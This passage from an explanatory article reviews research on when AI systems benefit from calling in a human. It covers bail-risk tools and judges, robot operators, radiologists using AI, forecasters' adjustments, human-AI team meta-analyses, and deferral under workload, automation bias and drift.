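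These estimates also assume, untestably, that the possible values of each variable have an order and that a higher value of the hidden factor never moves the result down that order. In a separate test where Triantafyllou and colleagues knew the true model, assuming the wrong order could cause large errors. The sepsis results changed little under five other randomly chosen orders, which is reassuring but doesn't show that any of them was right.

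### What the court trial could measure

The bail trial in Dane County measured the effect of an algorithm's advice despite the selective labels. It randomised whether the judge saw the tool's recommendation, and a judge made the decision either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, an interim sample of about 40% of the trial's cases.

The judge can make two kinds of error. A *wrong release* is a release after which the defendant misses court or commits a crime. A *needless cash bail* is cash bail set for a defendant who would have done neither if released without a deposit. The court can observe wrong releases but not needless cash bails. The invented figures below show how randomisation helps.

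| Decision and behaviour | 1,000 cases without advice | 1,000 cases with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, behaved well | 600 | 580 |
| Released, misbehaved | 200 | 190 |
| Cash bail | 200 | 230 |

People were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups should contain about the same number who would behave well if released. With advice, the judge released 20 fewer of these people, and so must have imposed 20 more needless cash bails. Wrong releases fell by 10, so advice added 10 errors overall. This comparison doesn't require the total number of needless cash bails, which is still unknown.

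In the real trial, the advice had no significant effect on either kind of error, and it didn't clearly make the judge better at choosing which recommendations to reject. The calculation assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be false if a judge frightened a defendant into behaving by mentioning the score. It also assumes that advice in one case doesn't influence the judge in the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this second assumption more plausible.

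No hearing tested the tool acting alone, so its performance can only be estimated as a range. If the judge released someone, the records show how that person behaved, whatever the tool recommended. The outcome is unknown when the judge required cash bail and the tool would have released the defendant, which happened in 9.4% of hearings without advice. The range runs from the tool's best result, if all of these defendants would have behaved well, to its worst, if none would have.

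This range was narrow enough to show that the tool would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues could also assess the language model Llama 3, which played no part in the trial. They gave it the same background information about each defendant, and it too was harsher than the judge and made more errors.

Whether the judge or the tool is better overall depends on how bad each kind of error is. For new violent crime, the judge was clearly better if a needless cash bail counted at least 0.35 times as much as a wrong release. For missed court dates, a needless cash bail had to count at least 1.63 times as much. So with equal weights, the comparison on missed court dates is less certain than it appears from the error rates reported elsewhere in the study. The tool was not clearly better at any weight from 0.01 to 100.

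They also searched for the cases in which advice would help. The best rule they found showed the recommendation only when the defendant had high risk scores and a warning for violence. It reduced errors about new crime by roughly one percentage point compared with never showing the recommendation, so choosing when to give advice offered little benefit in this court.

The study defines a correct decision by what the defendant would do if released without a deposit. It doesn't establish whether cash bail would have prevented a crime, since some people would commit one either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that considering the outcomes both with and without cash bail generally requires stronger assumptions.

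### Measuring how well a system chooses its calls

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and calls a person in 200 of them. If it called in every case, the person would rescue 80 and spoil 30. The calls it actually makes rescue 50 and spoil 10. A good evaluation would include these figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed calls | (80 − 50) / 80 | 37.5% of the cases a person would rescue |
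| Needless calls | (200 − 50) / 200 | 75% of calls |
| Harmful overrides | 10 / 200 | 5% of calls |
| Net gain | 50 − 10 | 40 extra successes |
| Expected gain from 200 random calls | 200 × (80 − 30) / 1,000 | 10 extra successes |
| Gain with perfect foresight | 80 − 0 | 80 extra successes |

As the last two rows show, the system's net gain is four times that of random calls, but only half of what perfect foresight would achieve with just 80 calls. Calling a person every time would add 50 successes, only 10 more than the system adds with a fifth of the calls.

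A single accuracy figure would hide most of this, because a system that predicted "a person won't help" in every case would be right 92% of the time but miss every case where a person would help.

The number of missed calls is the hardest figure to obtain, because the misses are among the 800 cases the AI handled alone. If the evaluator sends 50 of those cases to a person at random, they can expect to find only about two of the 30 misses. The evaluator should therefore report an interval for the number of missed calls and how many cases they sent at random.

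Checking the system's calibration also requires sending some cases to a person at random. The system will already have asked for help in many high-scoring cases, but an evaluator can check the low scores only if a person reviews some of those cases too. Suppose a person reviews 100 randomly sampled cases in which the system put the chance that help would improve the outcome at 2%. If the person improves 8 of them, the system is probably underestimating how often help would improve such cases.

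Good calibration alone doesn't make a system useful. A system that gave every case an 8% chance would be perfectly calibrated in this example, but it would have no basis for choosing one case over another, so its calls would do no better than random ones.

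## Do people improve outcomes when they step in?

Whether it is worth asking a person to step in depends on what that person then does. Researchers have measured the effects of interventions by robot operators, judges, radiologists and sales forecasters. In most of these settings, people improved some outcomes and worsened others. A system that chooses when to ask for help can benefit from the improvements only if it has information beforehand that distinguishes those cases from the rest.

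### Robot operators

In DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, which ended in 2021, groups of robots searched tunnels and caves for objects such as ropes, backpacks and mannequins standing in for survivors. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, recreated the task at a test site in Brisbane with robots from one of the competition's top teams. Two expert operators each ran three pairs of 30-minute missions. In the first mission of each pair, the operator could steer the robots, send them to particular areas or leave them alone. In the second, the robots explored by themselves, and the operator only confirmed the objects they reported.

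The robots found 90 of 96 objects with an operator's help and 81 without it.

| Pair | Course | Found with operator | Found by robots alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 13 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| 6 | 3 | 16 | 16 |

(The last column adds up to 79. The total of 81 seems to include two objects in the fourth pair that the operator confirmed after time had run out.)

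Most of the operators' advantage came from the third pair. The unaided robots got held up on the second course, where an obstacle had narrowed a passage. The operator thought that driving one robot a little way past a chair, or setting a couple of waypoints, would have been enough to get it exploring again. Without this pair, the operators would lead 76 objects to 72.

But in the fourth pair, on the same course, the robots found 14 objects without an operator, as many as they found with one. So even someone who knew about the narrow passage could not have been sure the robots would need help with it.

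Some of the gain came from correcting an object's label or position, not from steering. Operators could do this only in the missions where they had full control, and one operator said that at least one point had depended on such a correction.

Operators couldn't always tell whether stepping in would help. While watching one unaided mission, an operator thought the robots had chosen paths that would leave them too little time, but they covered the area quickly. After another, an operator said he would have moved a robot away from some grass where it later fell, though he wasn't sure this would have helped. One operator said that being in a worse mood had made him want to intervene more often. A system trained on records of when operators step in would also learn from interventions prompted by mood.

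Stepping in can also do damage. One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which he and a colleague didn't trust the robots to drive themselves, so they took over by hand. The robots rolled over and broke some of their hardware.

The two operators had about 100 runs of experience each, so the comparison doesn't show how well other people would do. The robots are also old now. One operator said at the time that their autonomy had advanced significantly in the previous 6 to 12 months, and later robots may need even less help.

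### Novices and experts

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, tested a wider range of people. They had 27 participants (11 novices, 11 with intermediate experience and 5 with a lot of experience) supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each participant saw the same recording of the robot and could intervene once per tunnel by placing a waypoint. Jiang and colleagues then ran the simulation forward from that point and compared the area the robot covered with the area it covered without intervention. Field missions can't provide both outcomes for the same situation.

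Robots covered significantly more ground with help from experienced or intermediate participants than when left alone, but not with help from novices, some of whose interventions made things worse. The evidence for differences between the groups is weaker than some of the individual comparisons suggest, because the overall test was only just significant (p = 0.036) and few participants were experienced.

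The benefit also depended on the tunnel. Human input generally increased the area covered in three of them, but in the fourth the robot did better alone. It made good progress there until late in the mission, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short, unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this, and anyone who had stepped in earlier couldn't, because they had already used their one intervention.

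Novices tended to intervene early, often because the robot had stopped or was close to a wall. More experienced participants gave it time to recover on its own, but they too sometimes intervened too soon. One said after a mission that the robot would probably have returned to the most efficient task if the participant had been more patient.

In this study, asking people how confident they were would have been a poor way for a robot to estimate how useful their help would be. Among the 19 participants who gave ratings, novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average and experienced participants at 6.8, although the novices' help was much less useful. Intermediate participants averaged only 4.2.

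Jiang and colleagues designed every tunnel to cause the robot trouble, so the average benefit was probably larger than it would be on an ordinary mission. The comparison is more useful for showing that the value of the same call for help can depend on who answers it. Most participants, especially the novices, also preferred the robot to ask for help rather than leave them to notice the problem.

### Judges who override a risk score

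In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. For each defendant, the judges received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases, detaining 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those whom it recommended detaining.

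A judge can reduce misconduct among released defendants by releasing fewer people, so Angelova and colleagues measured how well each judge chose by comparing the judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss court or face a new arrest. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If 14 of those would have misbehaved, the judge's choices raised the misconduct rate from 17.5% to 20%.

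The judge will have jailed some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would release, which creates the selective labels problem. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so Angelova and colleagues addressed the problem by comparing judges with different release rates. For example, suppose that among defendants with low scores, the misconduct rate is 14% for judges who release 80% and 15% for judges who release 90%. Extending the line suggests a rate of about 16% if a judge released all of them.

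On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. They also estimate that nearly 70% of all judges would have done better by choosing at random.

The successful judges are hard to recognise in advance. They resembled the other judges in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar kinds of defendants. It would therefore be hard for a program to tell good overrides from bad ones using only a defendant's record and risk scores.

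The difference seems to come from how judges used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to set monetary bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. In the court records, the less successful judges relied too heavily on weak signals such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case where another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

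Angelova and colleagues can estimate how many good judges there are, about 10% of the 62, or six people. But they say their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify those six reliably. A court that wanted to let only the best judges override the algorithm would therefore have difficulty using these estimates to choose them.

These results seem to conflict with the randomised trial in Dane County, where the judge made fewer errors than the tool would have made, but the two studies measure different things. The Dane County comparison used the tool's recommendations unchanged and counted needless cash bail as an error. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to be exactly as lenient as each judge, so being too harsh could not count against it. They also assumed that preventing misconduct is the only legitimate aim, as the law requires in the city they studied,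 and their results were similar under several definitions of misconduct.

The algorithm was a simple points system, but among released defendants it predicted misconduct about as well as more sophisticated methods, so a newer model using the same records might not do much better. A model that could also read about a defendant's mental health or finances might capture some of what the best judges knew.

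### Radiologists with and without AI

Judges normally see the algorithm's recommendation before they decide. An experiment can separate what people know from how they use the algorithm's advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. They used the combined opinions of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer.

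The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, but seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, because their answers moved towards the AI's. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, so they could contribute useful information beyond the X-ray.

The average hid both gains and losses. Accuracy improved when the AI was very confident and fell when it was uncertain. AI assistance also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt the accuracy of those who were already confident. Suppose a radiologist correctly puts the chance of a collapsed lung at 90%, and the AI's estimate is 50%. If the radiologist then lowers the estimate to 75%, the AI's uninformative prediction has made a good answer worse.

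Agarwal and colleagues found two errors behind this pattern. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and, like the people in Amin and colleagues' model, ignored how much those predictions overlapped with their own evidence. The first error alone would only reduce the benefit of AI help, but the second can make decisions worse than they would be without it.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to divide the work, given both accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. Depending on the AI's prediction, each case could go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could also see the prediction. Under the best division, most cases went to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and few went to a radiologist with AI help. Many more would have gone to a radiologist with AI help if radiologists had weighed the predictions correctly.

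Some of the value of human input was predictable here because the AI's prediction was available before any radiologist looked at the case. CoDoC also uses the AI's prediction to decide when to rely on clinicians. However, the division of cases between radiologists and the AI was calculated from experimental data, and the study did not test it in a hospital. The AI model also dates from 2019, and with a more accurate one, the best division would probably leave more cases to the AI.

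### Can experience predict who benefits?

A hospital might instead choose which radiologists should get AI help. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for characteristics that would identify those radiologists, using data from 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. The study isn't fully independent evidence, because it shares several researchers with Agarwal and colleagues' paper and has a similar design.

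Radiologists estimated the probability of a disease on a scale from 0 to 100, and their error was the distance from the correct probability. Without AI, they were off by between 6 and 14 points on average. AI help reduced this error by up to 1.4 points for some radiologists and increased it by up to 1.3 points for others.

Yu and colleagues divided the radiologists in half with hindsight, according to how much they had benefited. After allowing for chance variation, the half who benefited more gained an average of 0.47 points and the other half lost 0.36. The researchers then used years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and familiarity with AI tools to try to predict who would benefit more. The group they expected to benefit more gained 0.07 points, and the other group gained 0.09. None of the three characteristics reliably predicted the benefit by itself either.

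Skill didn't predict the benefit any better, though a careless analysis would have wrongly suggested that weaker radiologists gain more from AI. Suppose two radiologists are equally good and normally err by 10 points. Reading a set of X-rays without AI, the first has bad luck and errs by 13 points, while the second has good luck and errs by 7. If both read the same X-rays again with a useless AI, they will probably each err by about 10. The first will seem to have gained 3 points from the AI and the second to have lost 3.

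Yu and colleagues avoided this by measuring skill on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another. The apparent link between poor skill and larger gains was then no longer statistically significant. The same mistake could affect tests of whether weaker operators gain most from a robot's advice, or whether a robot gains most from help where it usually does badly.

Whether the AI was right did matter. Inaccurate predictions made radiologists less accurate overall and on half of the individual diagnoses. A hospital doesn't know beforehand which predictions are wrong, but it can use the AI's confidence as a rough guide.

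Other evidence about experience is mixed. In *The virtual reference radiologist*, a small 2023 study, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 75.4% to 78.3% with AI help, but the overall increase was not statistically significant. Less experienced radiologists improved the most. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, which pools studies of three-dimensional mammography, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists.

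*Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* reports that junior doctors using AI were less accurate than senior doctors using it, after adjustment for scan type. Because this compares only their final accuracy, the juniors could still have gained more from the AI if the gap between the two groups was wider without it.

### Forecasters who adjust the numbers

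Sales forecasting allows an unusually clean test because a company can record the computer's forecast, the planner's adjusted version and the eventual sales, then calculate which forecast was closer. As long as the adjustment didn't affect sales, the company doesn't have to guess what would have happened without the planner.

Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues used more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies to study whether planners' adjustments improved accuracy in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009). At three of the companies, the adjustments helped on average. Larger adjustments tended to bring larger improvements, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, which were also more often in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues took this as a sign of optimism among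 planners.

A plausible reason is that planners make large changes when they know something specific. If a supermarket has just dropped a product, a planner may cut the forecast from 1,000 units to 600. The computer's forecast is based only on past sales, so it doesn't account for the supermarket's decision. A small change, such as raising the forecast from 1,000 to 1,020, is more likely to reflect a vague feeling that sales will be good.

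The size and direction of an adjustment are useful predictors because the company can see both before it knows the sales. It could accept large cuts automatically and ask for a written reason for small increases. But the company sees size and direction only after the planner has done the work, so they can't help it decide which products to ask a planner about.

The computer forecasts in this study came from older statistical methods. A modern system that accounts for promotions and cancelled orders would leave planners with less to add, so the same rule might no longer work.

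Reducing random variation in people's judgements may help more than giving them extra information. Angelova and colleagues cite research on a large forecasting tournament in which the methods that improved people's forecasts worked mainly by reducing this variation. This fits their own finding that the less successful judges reacted to things that had little to do with the defendant.

### Why an average loss can contain large gains

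Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured how well people did alone, how well an AI did alone, and how well they did together. Because the experiments used different measures, Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = (average score together − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

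with a small correction for experiments with few participants. The standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary. If it is 10 points on a test, a g of −0.23 means that the combination scored 2.3 points lower than the comparison.

| Experiments | Comparison | g |
|---|---|---|
| All | people alone | +0.64 |
| All | better of people and AI | −0.23 |
| Those where people did better than the AI | better of people and AI | +0.46 |
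| Those where the AI did better than people | better of people and AI | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | better of people and AI | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text | better of people and AI | +0.19 (not significant) |

AI help therefore improved people's performance on average, but using only the person or only the AI, whichever was better, would have produced better results. The average describes few of the experiments well, because almost 98% of the variation in the second row reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance differences between samples of participants.

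These differences can be large, as two tasks from one set of experiments show. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake and identified birds in pictures, using the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate at both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. Simple arithmetic supports this. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them would judge 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds correctly. People came within 5 points of this ceiling on the birds but fell 19 points short on the reviews, where they would have done better by always accepting the AI's answer.

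The same task can also involve both losses and gains, as with Mueller and Pearl's imaginary drug. Suppose an AI processes 1,000 insurance claims and gets 850 right. A clerk then reviews every claim and can override the AI.

| Claims | Number | Rescued | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With handwritten notes | 100 | 30 | 5 | +25 |
| Without | 900 | 20 | 75 | −55 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 80 | −30 |

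Reviewing every claim lowers the number of correct decisions to 820, while reviewing only those with handwritten notes raises it to 875. The improvement depends on knowing in advance that handwriting matters. Similar advance knowledge was hard to get for the judges and for the choice of radiologists.

The meta-analysis is weaker evidence about an AI that acts alone and occasionally calls a person, because in more than 95% of the systems the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. It also compares the combination with either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever scored higher in the same experiment. That baseline is hard to match in practice because an organisation has to choose between them beforehand. When people and the AI are about equally good, the higher score is partly luck, which makes the combination look slightly worse than it is.

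### Does newer AI change the result?

Most of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis predate the widespread use of generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the first one. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53), but again did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

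That loss is larger than the −0.23 in the earlier analysis, but the margins of error overlap, so it isn't good evidence that the loss has grown. The estimate also rests on only the 171 of 1,955 results that included a measurement of the AI working alone. The rest can show that AI helps people, but not whether the people added anything to the AI.

The combination did better when people and the AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task. However, only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate parts in advance, and their gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues' finding concerned whole cases rather than parts of a task, but both findings favour giving people and the AI separate work over having a person revise everything the AI produces.

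The newer result is still only an association, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks or more skilled participants. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments to test whether dividing the work causes the improvement.

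## Why do estimates fail after deployment?

An estimate of when human input helps is based on particular cases, particular people and one version of an AI. All of these can change after deployment, and some change because of the requests for human input.

### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar cases

Suppose the vehicle at the bridge learned to judge bridges from pictures of concrete ones. It reaches an old wooden bridge and estimates a 98% chance that it is intact, although the flood has broken half of all such bridges. With the original scores, the vehicle calculates that perfect information would add only 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 points. If a call deducts 5 points, the vehicle crosses without asking. Crossing is really worth 50 points on average, and someone who knew the state of the bridge could have raised that to 80.

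Calling the 80% observer wouldn't have helped either. If the observer said "broken", the vehicle would combine the warning with its own estimate, still put the chance of an intact bridge at about 92%, and cross. Weighing the observer's answer is better than obeying it only if the AI's own probabilities are reasonable. Here, a vehicle that always followed the observer's answer would average 70.

A separate score that predicts when to call a person has the same blind spot if it is trained on the same records. It can learn to send wooden bridges to a person only if the records include wooden bridges that the AI misjudged. Otherwise, the score for a wooden bridge depends on which familiar bridges it resembles.

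Tests on blurred and noisy images in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) provide some evidence of this. The paper compared two ways of training a system to defer. With one, lowering the penalty for deferring sometimes made the system defer less often, when it should have deferred more. The other performed poorly, particularly on noisy images. The paper concludes that learned deferral struggles with unfamiliar data. Blur and noise are fairly simple kinds of unfamiliarity, so these tests don't show how such systems would handle a new disease or a new type of damage.

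One remedy is a *novelty detector*, which measures how much a case differs from the training cases and calls a person if the difference is large, however confident the AI is. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It would call a person for 90 unfamiliar cases and 495 familiar ones. It would probably flag the wooden bridge, but it would miss a concrete bridge with washed-out foundations that looks just like an intact one.

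Random calls can catch that bridge because they don't depend on any score. But they find rare problems slowly, so they are more useful for discovering a recurring weakness than for protecting against it the first time it appears. The law professor Nicholson Price similarly recommends that experts audit random samples of a medical AI's work after its release, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

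### More calls, worse answers

The observer's accuracy may also depend on how many vehicles call. Suppose it is 80% with 10 calls an hour but only 65% with 30. The 10 calls are worth 10 × 8.8 = 88 points, while the 30 calls are worth 30 × 1.9 = 57. A designer who measured accuracy at 10 calls and assumed it would hold at 30 would predict 30 × 8.8 = 264 points.

Each of the 30 calls still has some value before the burden of asking is subtracted, so a system that evaluates them one at a time could approve them all. But the extra calls make the answers to the others worse. If accuracy fell linearly between 10 and 30 calls, the total value would peak at about 109 points with 18 calls.

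Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, show how to choose calls for a whole batch of tasks:

1. Take a possible number of referrals, and look up how accurate the operator is with that many.
2. For each task, subtract the expected cost of the operator's decision from the expected cost of the AI's.
3. Pick the tasks with the largest differences, up to the number in step 1, and add those differences together.
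4. Repeat for every possible number of referrals, and use the one with the highest total.

They prove that this gives the lowest expected cost if the accuracy figures are right and the operator's and AI's observations are independent given the true answer.

In their example, each object on a radar screen is either hostile or harmless. Missing a hostile object carries a loss of 12, and a false alarm carries a loss of 8. Suppose an object has a 5% chance of being hostile. The AI would label it harmless, with an expected loss of 0.05 × 12 = 0.6. An operator with few objects to check misses 13% of hostile objects and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, so the expected loss is about 0.46. If a heavy load raises those rates to 30% and 20%, the expected loss is 1.7. Referring the object to the operator therefore reduces the expected loss only when the load is light.

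Kaza and colleagues first measured how accuracy varied with workload, using 18 participants who had two minutes to label 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects by following a decision tree. The results roughly matched a simple model in which the operator spends 12 seconds on each object, finishes at most 10, and leaves the computer to label the rest at random. In that model, operators judge the objects they reach equally well under a heavy workload, and accuracy falls only because they run out of time.

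Next, 14 new participants worked through objects from 12 batches of 30 under two policies. One used the method above and rarely referred more than 9 objects per batch, while the other always referred 7 chosen at random. Losses from mistakes were significantly lower under the first policy (p = 1.6 × 10⁻¹²).

This is strong evidence for choosing the right objects to refer, but weaker evidence for adjusting how many to refer, because both policies accounted for the effect of workload. In simulations, a third policy that chose objects carefully but always referred the same number did almost as well as the best one. The experiments may also understate the harm from overload. Kaza and colleagues excluded anyone who completed less than 55% of their tasks, which removed 10 of the 28 people in the first experiment. Participants could also rest between rounds, so the study didn't test fatigue.

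*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) addresses changes in a person's accuracy, such as those caused by fatigue, by making the decision to defer depend on the person's recent results. In tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection, the method adapted to these changes better than earlier methods. It requires prompt feedback on whether the person was right, which a moderation company might get within hours but a cancer screening programme might not get for years.

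The mix of cases can matter as well as their number. In a user study in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), participants were less accurate on whichever type of case made up most of their work. After a long run of identical answers, they were more likely to switch wrongly to the other answer. So if an AI sends a moderator mostly abusive posts, the moderator may start to doubt that so many can be abusive. The researchers suggest that telling moderators to expect an uneven mix might help, but they don't report testing this.

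### How a call changes the person's judgement

Designers often use records of people working without AI to estimate the value of calling in a person. This assumes that people judge a case the same way when an AI has just passed it to them.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the assumption with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. The AI had to detect whether each photograph contained an animal, and it deferred on about 1% of them. The researchers showed 198 people 80 of these difficult photographs, 20 with each of four kinds of message. They chose the photographs so that the AI's prediction was right for half of them.

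People were right 58.4% of the time when they saw neither the AI's prediction nor that it had deferred. When they were told only that the AI had deferred, accuracy rose to 61.9%. Bondi and colleagues think people may have expected a difficult picture and concentrated harder, but they didn't measure how long people spent on each picture.

Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy overall. When people saw only the prediction, a correct one raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. People and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same photographs, so people were often already unsure when they saw a wrong prediction. These results suggest that a system should show people that it has deferred but hide its prediction, although Bondi and colleagues doubt that this would hold for every task.

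A later study of clinicians gives more reason for doubt. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to make treatment decisions for patients with acute respiratory failure, using cases based on real hospital ones. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and the AI gave a separate prediction for each condition. One group saw every prediction. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to do harm, almost all of which were wrong. The table covers only the decisions affected by those predictions.

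| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Missed a needed treatment | Gave an unneeded treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's harmful predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the unneeded treatments but not the missed ones. When the AI showed no prediction about pneumonia, some clinicians may have concluded that the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that a missing prediction didn't mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the two groups also differed in age and profession.

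The difference in overall accuracy between the deferral message and no AI was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. Without those diagnoses, a real system would hide some helpful predictions and show more of the harmful ones, so its results could be worse.

Deferring on some cases can also affect how people respond to advice on others. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes a personal finance experiment that compared an AI that always gave advice with one that withheld it on randomly chosen decisions. The quality of the advice was the same in both conditions. Withholding some advice made people who considered themselves experts more likely to accept the advice they did receive, and tended to make others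 less likely to accept it. An estimate based on one group of users could therefore be wrong for another, even if both groups are equally good at the task.

AI advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using difficult questions that the AI got wrong. People with access to the AI almost never declined to answer. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without access, but were nearly twice as confident. Rewarding accuracy and penalising mistakes reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

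This matters for calls because an answer of "I can't tell" lets a robot take another picture or ask someone else, whereas a confident guess may send it the wrong way. The safest remedy is probably to test people with the exact message and display they will see in use, and to include the option of not answering.

### Following a failing AI

People who check an AI's recommendations are supposed to notice if it starts to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether they do with 48 people who classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They describe all 48 as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

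The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate. They then played 40 recordings in four blocks of 10, with recommendations edited to be right 90%, 60%, 50% and finally 0% of the time. Half the participants saw the recommendation before hearing the recording. The others had to give their own answer first, and could change it after seeing the recommendation.

Participants' final answers were right 81% of the time in the first of four blocks and 58% in the last. Half of the participants also answered before seeing the AI's recommendation, which gives an estimate of how well people do without it. The accuracy of these first answers did not change significantly across the blocks. In the first block, participants would have done better by always accepting the AI's recommendation. In the other three, their final answers were more accurate than the AI's recommendations but less accurate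 than the first answers.

Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants made an error whenever they followed one. Their error rate of about 42% is therefore also the rate at which they followed wrong recommendations. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites similar, older results for mammograms, in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases.

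Answering before seeing the recommendation didn't protect people from bad advice, although Schlicker and colleagues had expected it to. In the last block, participants who had answered first were right 52% of the time after seeing the recommendation, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Each group had only 24 people, and their results varied widely, so this is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but better evidence that a hospital can't rely on it as a safeguard.

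Only 6 of the 48 participants said unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes. Those who answered first became less confident in their own answers, although their accuracy had not fallen, and they lost this confidence before they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the claim of 96% accuracy may have led them to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

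The blocks in the trial always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, so the effect of that mismatch can't be separated from the effect of the bad advice. The AI also went from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, which is much faster than most real ones would fail, and a slower failure might be harder to notice.

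Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor the AI themselves, since they can see patterns across many patients. Answering before seeing the AI's advice could be useful for this, even though it didn't help individual participants. If doctors working alone are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent of the AI's, their first answers would disagree with a 90%-accurate AI on 26% of recordings and with a 60%-accurate one on 44%. A hospital that pooled these answers could detect a drop in accuracy from 90% to 60% within about a hundred recordings. It would still need to check some cases against the correct answers, because disagreement also rises when the doctors get worse.

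### Losing skill through lack of practice

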